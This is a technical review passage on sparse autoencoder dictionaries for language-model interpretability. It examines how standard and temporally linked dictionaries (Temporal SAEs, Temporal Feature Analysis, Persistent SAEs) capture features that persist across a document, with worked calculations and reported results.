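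Such small gains are compatible with strong persistence. If a latent for French already fires at every token of a French text, its earlier activations add no information. The test detects only persistent information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct at the current token and that a fixed share of an earlier activation can restore, and the small gains indicate that the dictionaries lose very little of this information.

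This test used a different control from the persistence test. Luo and colleagues kept the natural documents as targets but took the earlier activations from unrelated spliced text. The error then rose slightly instead of falling, which shows that the gain depends on real context. But the unrelated text shares neither a document nor a sentence with the target, so this control can't distinguish document-level context from sentence-level context. The gain at lag 1 could come entirely from phrases and sentences. Only gains at longer lags suggest that context beyond the sentence matters, and Gemma's gain almost vanishes at those lags.

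### Differences between latents

Carry-over varies between latents. At lag 1, the average fitted weight was between 0.07 and 0.09, so the best correction typically added less than a tenth of the previous activation. Between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, depending on the model and dictionary. With activations from spliced text, the average weight was close to zero. Luo and colleagues conclude that a sizeable minority of latents carry nothing forward. The sign alone can't establish how many, since about half of all weights would be positive by chance if there were no effect.

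Luo and colleagues propose a dictionary that learns what share of each latent's activation to retain from one token to the next. On Pythia-160M, the median share was about 0.14, and 90% of latents had shares between roughly 0.03 and 0.46. Latents with larger shares also had higher measured persistence, but even at a share of 0.46, only 2% of an activation is left after five tokens. Persistence over hundreds of tokens must therefore come mainly from the hidden states, which keep activating the latent as the text goes on.

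Document-level features are the hardest to place in this spread. Luo and colleagues used 128 documents in one comparison of the learned shares with measured persistence, so a feature that occurs in 1% of documents would appear in about one of them. That document alone could supply the required 256 activations, but the feature's persistence would then be measured from a single text.

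## How standard dictionaries encode a feature that stays on

Some directions persist in the hidden states for hundreds of tokens, and a standard dictionary encodes each of them again at every token. With a sparsity budget of k = 20 per token, the code of a 500-token document allows 10,000 activations. If five features stay on throughout, they use 2,500 of those activations, while recording each feature once for the whole document would take only five.

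Repetition alone doesn't count against persistent features, because each activation uses up budget but also reduces the reconstruction error at its token. A feature that is active on 500 tokens of one document uses the same total budget as one that is active on one token in each of 500 documents, and reduces the error by the same total amount, if their strengths and the other features around them are the same. The 2,500 activations are wasteful only compared with a method that can use more than one token at a time.

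What matters to a standard dictionary is how strong the feature is at each token. If the latents' directions are at right angles, the part of the L1 loss that concerns a feature of strength a is (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's activation. The best activation is

$$z = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0),$$

so the latent is off wherever a is below λ/2. A document-level feature could well be that weak at single tokens. The model can collect it from many earlier positions through attention, so no one hidden state needs to carry much of it.

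### Steady features and flickering latents

Suppose λ = 1 and the strength of the French feature drifts between 0.4 and 0.6 over a French text. The latent switches on and off as the strength crosses 0.5, although the text is equally French throughout. This is spurious localization, in which a latent represents a property of the whole passage but its activity makes that property look specific to particular tokens.

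TopK can produce the same pattern through competition. Suppose k is 20 and the French feature has a steady strength. If the number of stronger features at a token follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 15, the French latent is off on 12% of tokens because at least 20 features are stronger there. If the mean is 20, it is off on 53%. The gaps then depend on how much else the model represents at each token, not on the language.

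The texts that activate such a latent most strongly might all be about medicine. A reader will notice the shared topic but not why the latent fires on one word and not the next, so the label "medicine" is correct but incomplete.

Flicker also makes it hard to measure how long a latent stays active. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) averages each latent's persistence over its firing episodes, and compares episodes that end at the first inactive token with episodes that bridge a single inactive token. Bridging didn't change the overall pattern of persistence across layers, but it can make the measured episodes much longer. For example, if a latent is active on a random 80% of a document's tokens, its episodes average 5 tokens without bridging and 29 with it.

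Feed-forward layers read hidden states one position at a time, but attention layers combine positions. This weakens one defence of token-by-token dictionaries, which holds that the single position is the right unit of analysis because the model itself reads one position at a time. If that were literally true, the model would predict each token from the current one alone. Until the last attention layer, a hidden state can be ambiguous on its own, because the model can still use the context to resolve it. The context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues studied may be an example, since the same direction seemed to mark different topics in different documents. Passages are therefore a reasonable unit to study, though this does not show that any particular feature is spread over several positions.

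### What the independent prior rules out

Lubana and colleagues derived their independent prior from the loss, and concluded that standard dictionaries can fail to capture how language unfolds over time. But an independent prior doesn't make the codes independent. Both the prior and the reconstruction error are separate for each token, so the probability of the codes given the hidden states is

$$P(f_1,\ldots,f_T \mid x_1,\ldots,x_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid f_t)\,P(f_t).$$

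A standard dictionary computes the code at each token from only the hidden state at that token, but a latent can still stay on for as long as the hidden states point along its direction.

The proof does establish that the dictionary can't use one token to interpret another. The document-level feature from earlier has a corpus density of 0.8% and an 80% chance of being on if it was on at the previous token. Suppose the current hidden state is 20 times as likely if the feature is on as if it is off. With the corpus density as the prior, the chance that the feature is on is 14%. Knowing that it was on one token earlier raises this to 99%. The prior makes little difference when the hidden state clearly indicates whether the feature is on.

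A corollary concerns the number of active latents, which Lubana and colleagues write as the L0 of each code:

$$P(\lVert f_1\rVert_0,\ldots,\lVert f_T\rVert_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\lVert f_t\rVert_0),$$

with the same distribution at every position. They interpret this as an assumption that the number of concepts stays about constant along a text. For TopK it does, since exactly k latents are active at every token. With L1 or BatchTopK, only the expectation before seeing the data is constant, and the code can use more latents where the hidden state calls for them. BatchTopK even departs slightly from independence. Its total is fixed, so extra latents at one token leave fewer for the rest, which gives the counts at any two of T tokens a correlation of −1/(T − 1). In a batch of thousands of tokens, that is negligible.

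### Switching between sets of latents

In a second proposition, Lubana and colleagues show when a small budget forces the set of active latents to change. Suppose the hidden states near a point x form a smooth surface with m dimensions, and the dictionary uses K latents per token. If K is less than m and the reconstruction error is low, some nearby points must have different sets of active latents. This is because reconstructions that use the same K latents can vary in at most K dimensions, so they can't closely match hidden states that vary in m.

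The main text states the condition as K ≤ m, but the proof in the appendix uses K < m. The stricter version is the safe one because if the hidden states lie on a line segment along one latent's direction, then m = 1, and a single latent (K = 1) reconstructs all of them without switching.

The proposition has limited implications for document-level features. The set of active latents counts as different if even one latent changes, so a French latent could stay on while others switch. "Nearby" means close in the space of hidden states, and the hidden states at neighbouring tokens can be far apart. The result also depends on how low the error is, because within a small enough region a fixed set of latents is never off by much, whatever m is. In the comparison by Lubana and colleagues, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries left 21% to 29% of the variance unexplained, and with that much error they could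 avoid some switching.

The rise in intrinsic dimension along a text also doesn't show that m exceeds the budget, because that estimate compares different texts with each other, while m describes the hidden states around a single point.

### The slow and fast parts of the signal

Lubana and colleagues also tested standard dictionaries directly, on hidden states from Gemma 2 2B. They split the hidden states along a story into a slow part and a fast part, at the frequency that gave each part half of the total energy. They compared each part with the dictionaries' codes using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes the similarity between every pair of tokens in each representation, then scores how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1.

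| Standard dictionary | Agreement with the slow part | Agreement with the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (ReLU) | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The codes therefore follow the fast part more closely, but they still capture some of the slow part. Knowing the hidden states' own scores would help, because even a perfect copy of those states wouldn't score 1 on either part.

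Other tests on stories had similar results. Grouping tokens by the similarity of their standard codes put related words from all over the story together instead of dividing the story into successive events. In 50 generated stories with clear event boundaries, the standard codes of two tokens generally had little in common, even when both tokens came from the same event.

These tests are poorly suited to measuring features that last for a whole document. In the earlier example, five of the 20 active latents stay on throughout the document. If every active latent has strength 1 and the other 15 are different at every token, the codes of two tokens from the same document have a cosine similarity of 5/20, or 0.25. Subtracting the document's average code, as the event test does, removes the five steady latents and lowers the similarity to about zero. The centring in CKA removes them too. A dictionary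 could therefore encode the language and genre of every story perfectly and still do badly on these tests. The tests do show that standard codes capture little of the features that last for part of a story, such as an event, compared with the features of single words.

### A latent for each word in each context

The steadiest encoding is a single broad latent, like the one that fired throughout base64 text in a small dictionary. Larger dictionaries often have many latents for one word, each for a different context. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the". A smaller dictionary had one latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one had separate latents for "the" in different fields, including one for machine learning, which raised the probability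 of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

In what Bricken and colleagues call a local code, each latent represents a word in a particular context, so no latent for physics needs to stay on during a physics text. One latent fires for "the" in physics, then another for the next word in physics, and so on. A compositional code instead has one latent for "the" and another for physics. For 1,000 words in 100 contexts, a compositional code needs 1,100 latents, while a complete local code needs 100,000.

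The sparsity penalty favours the local code if the dictionary has enough latents for it. Suppose the two features each have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. Separate latents have a total activation of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same hidden state with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces the L1 penalty by 29% and halves the number of active latents.

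The model itself may also represent the combination because this improves its predictions. If it represented "the" and physics separately, it would have to add a preference for words that follow "the" to a preference for physics words. A dedicated feature can predict physics nouns more sharply. Bricken and colleagues think this explanation is partly true, but that the penalty could also push the code too far towards local latents. A better dictionary should recover the physics feature if the penalty is the cause. But if the model does store the combinations, some of its information about physics is in features that are active only briefly in the model itself.

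Local latents can still carry information about the shared context. If each points halfway between the direction for physics and the direction for a different word, any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues found that latents for the same context clustered together, so adding up the activity of a cluster may recover a steady signal.

Tokenization can also break up a latent's activity, as it did for the Arabic latent. Most Tamil characters take two tokens, and the model would naturally alternate between one feature for the first token and another for the second, so neither would stay on for two tokens in a row.

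### When specific latents absorb a broad one

A dictionary can also keep a latent for the broad feature that fails to fire on some inputs where the feature is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features in a hierarchy, where a child feature is never active without its parent. They used four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, one active in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, an L1 dictionary with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features (the child) could occur only with the common one (the parent), the child's latent learned the sum of both directions, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. They called this feature absorption. Reconstruction stays perfect and the code becomes sparser, as in the example of "the" in physics.

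In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a latent fired on words that start with S and identified them with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the initial-S direction as the first latent's was, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the initial-S direction. Ablating the "short" latent removed the model's knowledge of the word's first letter, but ablating only the part of it outside the initial-S direction had no significant effect.

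Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had released. Changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not get rid of it. The letter latents tended to be precise but miss many words at a low L0, and with a higher L0 they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

Their tests used spelling, which changes with every word, but a document-level feature should be especially prone to absorption because so many more specific features can imply it. For example, a feature for any word that exists only in French implies that the text is French. If words with absorbing latents make up a random 30% of the tokens in French texts, the French latent is active only on the other 70%, in runs that average 3.3 tokens. The gaps would fall on particular words, much as the Arabic latent skipped the prefix "al-".

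Absorption and spurious localization affect the reconstruction differently. When another latent absorbs French, the reconstruction at that token still contains the French direction. When the feature is too weak to overcome the sparsity penalty or fit within the budget of active latents, the direction is missing. Luo and colleagues added back a share of earlier activations and found little missing, so gaps in their dictionaries probably come more often from other latents absorbing the feature than from its loss. The test is not conclusive, because it couldn't add a feature only where it was missing.

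*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how Karvonen and colleagues later replaced ablation with a direct measure of what each latent contributes. They take words that a trained classifier classifies correctly but the main latents miss, and check whether another active latent points in the classifier's direction. The same method would work for French or medicine, with a classifier for the document's language or topic.

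*Feature Hedging* (2025) examines dictionaries with too few latents for the features. When a parent feature and its child shared one latent, the latent learned mostly the parent's direction plus a smaller part of the child's. This latent stays on, but its direction is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar mixing when the sparsity budget was too small.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" almost in the opposite sense, for a shared parent direction that replaces the separate children. It gives a boundary at

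$$\lambda_c = \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1},$$

where k is here the number of active children and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the parent. A simple comparison of costs gives the same boundary. Keeping k children separate costs kλ. Using only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α² per child, or kα² in total. The parent is cheaper when λ is above λ_c. A heavier penalty can therefore favour a single broad latent, if its children differ from it only slightly.

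### Latents that depend on a few tokens

A latent can distinguish one kind of document from another by responding only to a few words that are common in the first. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that seemed to mark step-by-step reasoning. They compared 64-token pieces of reasoning text and general web text, and kept the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two. For each latent, they computed the share of its total activation that came from the 30 vocabulary items that activated it most. They also inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary text to see whether the latent responded.

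The main experiments covered two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, with seven combinations of model and layer.

| Source of the reasoning texts | Average share of activation from 30 tokens | Latents with more than half from 30 tokens | Latents that responded to inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 40–57% | 30–52% | 45–90% |
| General questions | 62–71% | 63–78% | 56–83% |

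Ma and colleagues then tested 248 of the latents that had not responded. For each latent, a language model wrote ordinary texts meant to activate it. The model also rephrased reasoning texts to stop the latent from firing while keeping the meaning of the texts. None of the latents qualified as a feature for reasoning itself. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic wording.

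The selection method makes the chosen latents more likely to depend on particular tokens, because it ranks latents by their highest activation in each text. This favours a latent with one strong peak over one that is moderately active throughout. The figures therefore describe latents that researchers would pick as reasoning features, not dictionaries in general. Some of the rejected latents may also track a real document-level feature other than reasoning, such as a formal style. In Gemma 2 2B, the model used in much of the work on persistence, only 1% to 2% of the selected latents responded strongly to inserted tokens.

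A calculation by Ma and colleagues shows how sparsity could favour such cues even if every direction in the dictionary is correct. They model the hidden state as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a component that varies randomly over many dimensions. If both have size 1 and λ is 0.2, the L1 penalty subtracts 0.1 from each activation and sets those below 0.1 to zero. The cue falls from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its energy (its squared size). If the random component is spread over 100 dimensions, its typical activation is about 0.1, and the code keeps 15% of its energy. With 900 dimensions, the code keeps 0.04%.

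This concerns how many dimensions a feature occupies, not how long it lasts. A language represented by one steady direction would behave like the cue. A broad topic may be more like the other component if the model represents it as many small differences, in which case the code might contain only the topic's most typical words.

### Why training shuffles the tokens

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the vectors so that each training batch would come from many contexts. Their batches had 8,192 vectors, and they drew 250 from each context, so an unshuffled batch would have covered about 33 contexts. The document-level feature that occurs in 1% of documents would have been absent from 72% of such batches and active on at least about 200 tokens in most of the others. In a shuffled batch, it would be active on about 66 tokens, give or take 8. Bricken and colleagues also list drawing too many tokens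 from each context as a likely cause of dead latents, which stop firing altogether during training.

The language model computes the hidden states while the text is still in order, so they keep their context after shuffling. A vector from the middle of a French article can represent French wherever it ends up in the training data. The independent prior comes from the loss, not from shuffling.

For BatchTopK, shuffling also changes which tokens compete for the budget. In an unshuffled batch, a few documents that need many latents could use most of the budget, and their persistent features would compete mainly with each other. Shuffling mixes tokens from these documents with tokens that need fewer latents. However, training that rewards similar codes at neighbouring tokens has to keep those tokens together. Bhalla and colleagues trained a dictionary this way and obtained smoother codes than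 with standard dictionaries.

### Pooling the codes of a document

A simple way to get a document-level code from a standard dictionary is to combine the codes of all the document's tokens. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the document. They used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B and texts of fewer than 2,048 tokens. This gives one vector per document, and each entry has a description such as "informal speech".

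Pooling keeps only a latent's highest activation in a text, so most flicker has little effect. A French latent that fires on only 10% of the tokens in a 500-token text gets almost the same value as one that fires on every token. Jiang and colleagues used the pooled codes to compare collections of documents, counting how many documents in each collection activated a given latent. They tested this on film descriptions sorted by genre and on answers written in different tones, and the latents with the largest differences mostly matched or resembled the known labels. The top latent for a casual tone was for slang and informal speech. The top latent for an organized tone was for transitions between questions and answers, which are a local sign of a property of the whole text.

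Pooled codes can also show which properties occur in the same documents. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with planted combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. They recovered the combinations from latents that were active in the same documents. A language model that read the texts directly found the combinations only some of the time.

Pooling does not change the dictionary, so a topic already split among latents for "the" and other words stays split. Pooling also makes the code much less sparse. In the document with a budget of 20, the pooled code contains the five steady latents and up to 7,500 brief ones. Misfires also add up, as they do in any count of documents.

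Taking the maximum also discards how long a latent was active, so one French quotation can score as high as a whole French article. Averaging the activations keeps that information. In a 500-token document, if latents have strength 1 whenever they fire, one that stays on throughout averages 1 and one that fires once averages 0.002. But the average also falls when the dictionary leaves gaps in a steady feature, a problem that taking the maximum avoids.

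## Dictionaries trained to link the codes of neighbouring tokens

Pooling combines the codes of a document after a standard dictionary has computed them. Three newer methods link the tokens during training. Bhalla and colleagues reward similar codes at adjacent tokens, Lubana and colleagues compute part of each code from earlier tokens, and Luo and colleagues let each latent keep a share of its previous activation. As Luo and colleagues note, slow feature analysis (Földiák, 1991; Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) already used slow change as a guide to high-level features.

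Bhalla and colleagues call their dictionary a Temporal SAE, and Lubana and colleagues use the same name in the published version of their paper. Here, "Temporal SAE" refers only to Bhalla and colleagues' method, and Lubana and colleagues' method goes by its earlier name, Temporal Feature Analysis.

### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues divide the dictionary before training into a high-level group of latents, meant for lasting properties such as the subject, and a low-level group for properties of single words. Of about 16,000 latents, 20% are in the high-level group and 80% in the low-level group. If f_t is the whole code and z_t its high-level part, the reconstruction loss is

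$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x_t-(W_H z_t+b)\rVert_2^2+\lVert x_t-(W_d f_t+b)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where W_H contains the high-level directions and W_d contains all of them. The high-level latents have to reconstruct the hidden state as well as they can alone, and the low-level latents supply what is missing. A Matryoshka dictionary has the same nested structure, so it makes a good comparison.

The contrastive loss is what makes the high-level group different. Each batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the corpus. With s for cosine similarity, the loss is

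$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\,s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}\;+\;\text{the same term with } t \text{ and } t-1 \text{ exchanged}.$$

The loss is low when a token's high-level code is more similar to its neighbour's code than to the codes in other pairs. A "French" latent helps lower the loss. If 1% of documents are French, about ten pairs in a batch of 1,024 would come from French texts, and the latent separates those ten from the rest. Telling the ten apart takes other features, such as the subject of each text. An "English" latent helps much less in a mostly English corpus, because it makes nearly all pairs more similar.

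Activations are never negative, so the similarity of two codes lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far training can lower the loss. With 1,024 pairs, each half of the loss is 6.93 if all codes are equally similar, and 5.93 if every token's code matches its neighbour's perfectly and has nothing in common with the codes of other pairs. Bhalla and colleagues note that contrastive losses usually apply to vectors that can also point in opposite directions, and they suggest a simpler loss for sparse codes as future work.

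The codes of neighbouring tokens are linked only during training. Afterwards, the encoder computes each code from a single hidden state, as a standard dictionary's encoder does.

Bhalla and colleagues trained their dictionaries on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK with an average of 20 active latents per token. The Temporal SAE did almost as well at reconstruction as the standard dictionaries. It explained 94% of the variance on Pythia, compared with 95% for the standard dictionaries, and 75% on Gemma, compared with 75% to 76%.

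To find out what the codes contained, the researchers trained classifiers on the codes for the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The classifiers predicted the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. They did clearly better with the Temporal SAE's codes than with the standard dictionaries' codes at predicting the subject and the question, and about as well at predicting the part of speech. Results on Wikipedia and on a collection of web pages were similar.

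The result for individual questions is weaker evidence than the result for subjects, because the loss itself rewards telling a token's neighbours apart from other text. Two history questions, however, are separate texts, and nothing in the training indicated that they belong together.

Bhalla and colleagues also measured how smoothly latents change. For every latent that fires in a passage, they took its largest change between adjacent tokens and divided it by the change in the hidden state at that step, so a lower score means a smoother latent. On Pythia, the high-level group averaged 0.09 and the low-level group averaged 0.17. The whole dictionary averaged 0.12, the same as the Matryoshka dictionary.

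This score is a poor measure of persistence because it depends on one jump. A latent that rises once from 0 to 5 and stays there scores the same as one that keeps flickering between 0 and 5, if the hidden state changes by the same amount at the largest jumps. A wavelet-based measure does capture repeated flicker, because it compares the energy of fast and slow variation over the whole passage. On that measure, the high-level group scored 3.9 and the inner group of the Matryoshka dictionary 7.9, but the two whole dictionaries scored 8.3 and 8.1. The contrastive loss seems to have sorted slow and fast variation into separate groups without making the whole code vary more slowly.

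The results depend on the details of the training. When each token was paired with a random token from the previous 25 instead of the adjacent one, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on individual questions, fell by 10 on parts of speech, and hardly changed on subjects. Making the high-level group half of the dictionary had much the same effect. When a plain penalty on the difference between adjacent codes replaced the contrast with other pairs, accuracy fell by 7 points on subjects and 10 on questions, and the high-level latents became less smooth.

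### Latents that carry on into the next text

Bhalla and colleagues joined four texts into one sequence: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a question about abelian groups. They plotted the eight most active latents. Most switched on or off near the boundaries between texts, and they changed fairly smoothly within each text. The standard dictionaries' strongest latents were noisier or stayed on through all four texts.

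Some of the Temporal SAE's latents kept firing in a later, unrelated text. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains information about the earlier text. The dictionary has no memory of its own, so whatever activates these latents must be in the current hidden state. But the later text could also activate them by itself. Running it without the preceding texts would distinguish the two explanations.

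Steering offers some evidence that these latents are useful for controlling a model. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened latents for about 30 concepts in Gemma, and a language model graded whether the output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. The Temporal SAE balanced these two goals better than two Matryoshka dictionaries, whose latents often made the model repeat itself when steered strongly. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the advantage to the high-level latents, which they define as the first 20% of the dictionary, but seven of the latents they list have numbers well outside that range. If the latents are numbered in dictionary order, part of the advantage came from latents that the contrastive loss did not apply to.

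The contrastive loss did not reduce absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a broad one. On a standard test, the average share absorbed was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka dictionary, a difference much smaller than the spread between cases.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues divide each hidden state instead of the dictionary. One part is predictable from earlier tokens, and the other is novel. Both use the same directions D:

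$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t}),$$

$$z_{p,t}=\mathrm{Attention}\big(\phi(D^{\top}x_t);\ \phi(D^{\top}x_1),\ldots,\phi(D^{\top}x_{t-1})\big),\qquad z_{n,t}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(D^{\top}(x_t-Dz_{p,t})\big).$$

The function φ, which includes a ReLU, turns each hidden state into a code with any number of active latents. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and combines those that match best, which gives the predictable part, z_p. The dictionary subtracts this part from the hidden state and encodes the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK, which gives the novel part, z_n. Only z_n has a sparsity budget. The independent prior now applies only to what is new at each token, and the rest of the code can depend on earlier tokens.

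The current hidden state determines which earlier tokens the layer combines, so "predictable" doesn't mean predicted in advance. The layer can therefore capture a repeated word as well as a continuing subject.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens. It explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, within a percentage point of a BatchTopK dictionary. They then measured what each part contributed.

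| Text | Predictable part's share of the norm | Variance explained by the predictable part alone | Variance explained by the novel part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76% | 11% | 64% |
| Web text | 81% | 17% | 66% |
| Code | 74% | 14% | 65% |

The predictable part makes up most of the reconstruction's norm but explains little of its variance. Lubana and colleagues interpret this as a slow signal that sets the average and a fast one that supplies the changes. They also connect the predictable part's share of the norm, roughly 80%, with the 80% of variance that 500 earlier hidden states could account for, but norm and variance are different quantities. A vector that is the same at every token of every text adds to the norm but not to the variance, so some of the predictable part's norm may not be specific to the document.

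The predictable part's similarity to the slow part of the hidden states is better evidence that it follows context. On CKA, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow signal and 0.18 against the fast one. The novel part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard dictionaries had reached only 0.35 to 0.37 on the slow signal. But the stories in this test had at most about 100 tokens, and the boundary between slow and fast was a cycle of about 20 tokens, so a "slow" signal here can span just a sentence or an event, much less than a document.

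Most of the 50 generated stories used earlier to test standard dictionaries were under 150 tokens long. On these stories, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. The novel codes separated events about as poorly as the standard codes did.

Part of this difference would appear in any code that averages over recent text. If each code were the average of the last 50 hidden states, the codes of two adjacent tokens would have 49 of those states in common. Tokens in the same event are closer together on average than tokens in different events, so averaging alone would make their codes more similar. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart, some separated by an event boundary and some not.

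A test on conversations comes closer to testing for a known persistent feature, because a speaker's turn lasts for many tokens whatever the words are. Lubana and colleagues ran the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats through the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and drew two-dimensional maps of the codes. Only the predictable part clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's, even though the dictionary had not been trained on hidden states from this version of the model. As with the bag-of-words clusters, they judged the separation by eye.

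Lubana and colleagues had the model read a random walk on a grid of nine words, from which it could learn which words were neighbours. They then moved the last token to another word's position on a map of the codes. When they used the predictable part of the codes, the model's next-word predictions shifted as the grid would suggest for four of the nine target words. Standard dictionaries produced essentially no such shifts.

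The predictable code isn't sparse, which is a drawback for anyone looking for document-level features. When Luo and colleagues trained the method themselves, an average token had about 2,700 active entries on Pythia-160M and 3,700 on Gemma, out of 16,384. A reader can use the code to see that two passages have similar context, but can't get a short list of features such as "French", "medicine" and "formal style" from it. Lubana and colleagues note that the codes vary along relatively few combined directions, and propose limiting the number of directions instead of the number of active entries. They gave readable descriptions to latents in the novel part, which is meant to leave out persistent information.

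Training can also divide the same hidden states between the predictable and novel parts in different ways. In some runs, the novel part explained the signal and the predictable part became useless. This was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama until Lubana and colleagues switched the novel part from TopK to BatchTopK. On a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama, the predictable part never accounted for most of the norm. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next word. The 80% share of context was measured on one layer in one successful kind of run, so it is not an estimate for language models generally.

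### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues keep a single sparse code and give every latent its own rate of forgetting. A BatchTopK encoder computes an activation a_j from the current hidden state. The latent then updates a running state h_j, and the decoder reads the state instead of the activation:

$$h_{t,j}=(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{t,j}+\lambda_j\,h_{t-1,j},\qquad \hat{x}_t=W_d h_t+b_d .$$

A latent with a λ of 0 works like an ordinary one, while a latent with a λ of 0.9 keeps 90% of its state from one token to the next. Training sets each λ using only the reconstruction error, up to a maximum of 0.999, and every state starts each sequence at zero. The factor 1 − λ keeps the state from growing without limit, so a constant activation of 1 eventually produces a state of 1.

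Without new activations, a state loses half its value after ln(0.5)/ln(λ) tokens.

| λ | Where the value occurs | Half-life in tokens | Tokens until a tenth remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Median on Pythia-160M | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.46 | 95th percentile on Pythia-160M | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | Slowest example shown for Pythia-160M | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.90 | For comparison | 6.6 | 22 |
| 0.92 | Slowest example shown for Gemma 2 2B | 8.1 | 27 |
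| 0.999 | Maximum | 693 | 2,301 |

Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens, much shorter than the longest possible half-life. At λ = 0.999, a latent with a constant activation would reach only 23% of its full strength by the end of a sequence. This slow start is a disadvantage when the feature is present from the first token, which creates pressure against such high values of λ during training.

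Sequence length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the short half-lives. When Luo and colleagues varied it from 32 to 512 tokens, the median λ rose only from 0.12 to 0.15, and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. Different starting values for λ led to nearly the same distribution. The size of the language model mattered more. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-12B, the median rose from 0.13 to 0.34 and the 95th percentile from 0.45 to 0.62, but even a λ of 0.62 means a half-life of only a token and a half.

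The slowest latents still make up more of the state than their number suggests. When the total size of the state is steady, the share carried over from the previous token equals the average λ, weighted by the size of each latent's state. Luo and colleagues measured this share at about 50% on Pythia and 65% to 70% on Gemma. The Pythia figure is higher than the λ of 95% of the latents, so the other 5% must supply a substantial part of the state.

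### What happens when the language changes

Suppose a text switches from English to French, and the reconstruction needs a French component of strength 1 from then on. A French latent with λ = 0.9 and a constant activation of 1 has a state of 0.1 at the first French token, and takes seven tokens to pass 0.5. An activation of 10 at the first French token would bring the state to 1 immediately, since 0.1 × 10 = 1, and activations of 1 would then keep it there. The encoder reads only the current token, so it can produce these activations only if the first French hidden state differs from later ones.

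The latent can't be switched off at once, because activations can't be negative and the state therefore can't fall by more than 10% per token. When the text returns to English, about half of the French component remains after seven tokens and a tenth after 22. Other latents could cancel it by pointing in the opposite direction, but they would use up part of the sparsity budget. At λ = 0.999, switching the latent on at once would take an activation of 1,000, and the French component would still be at half strength 693 tokens after the French ended.

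A slow latent could use fewer activations over a stretch of French. In the earlier 500-token document, five features that stay on throughout used 2,500 of the 10,000 activations. With λ = 0.9, each could fire once every seven tokens, and the five together would use about 360. Their strength would drop to about half between firings, making the reconstruction less accurate. If the French component is equally strong in every hidden state, an ordinary latent with λ = 0 reconstructs it exactly, which may be one reason so few latents learn a long memory.

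### What the slow latents contain

Luo and colleagues call the 1% of latents with the highest λ slow and the half with the lowest λ fast. The dictionary for Gemma has 164 slow latents. Typical descriptions of slow latents were cosmology, ethnic conflict and microbes in alpine soils, while fast latents responded to things like "all of" or the start of an SQL command. Slower latents were relatively more likely to fire at punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones at nouns.

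The slow latents are smooth because the running state averages their activations. They scored 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma, against about 0.15 for standard dictionaries, where lower scores mean smoother activations. Before averaging, the activations scored 0.21 and 0.26, so slow latents fire more unevenly than ordinary ones. They were also harder to explain. A language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would fire. On Gemma, these predictions scored 0.79 for slow latents, 0.89 for fast ones and 0.87 for a BatchTopK dictionary.

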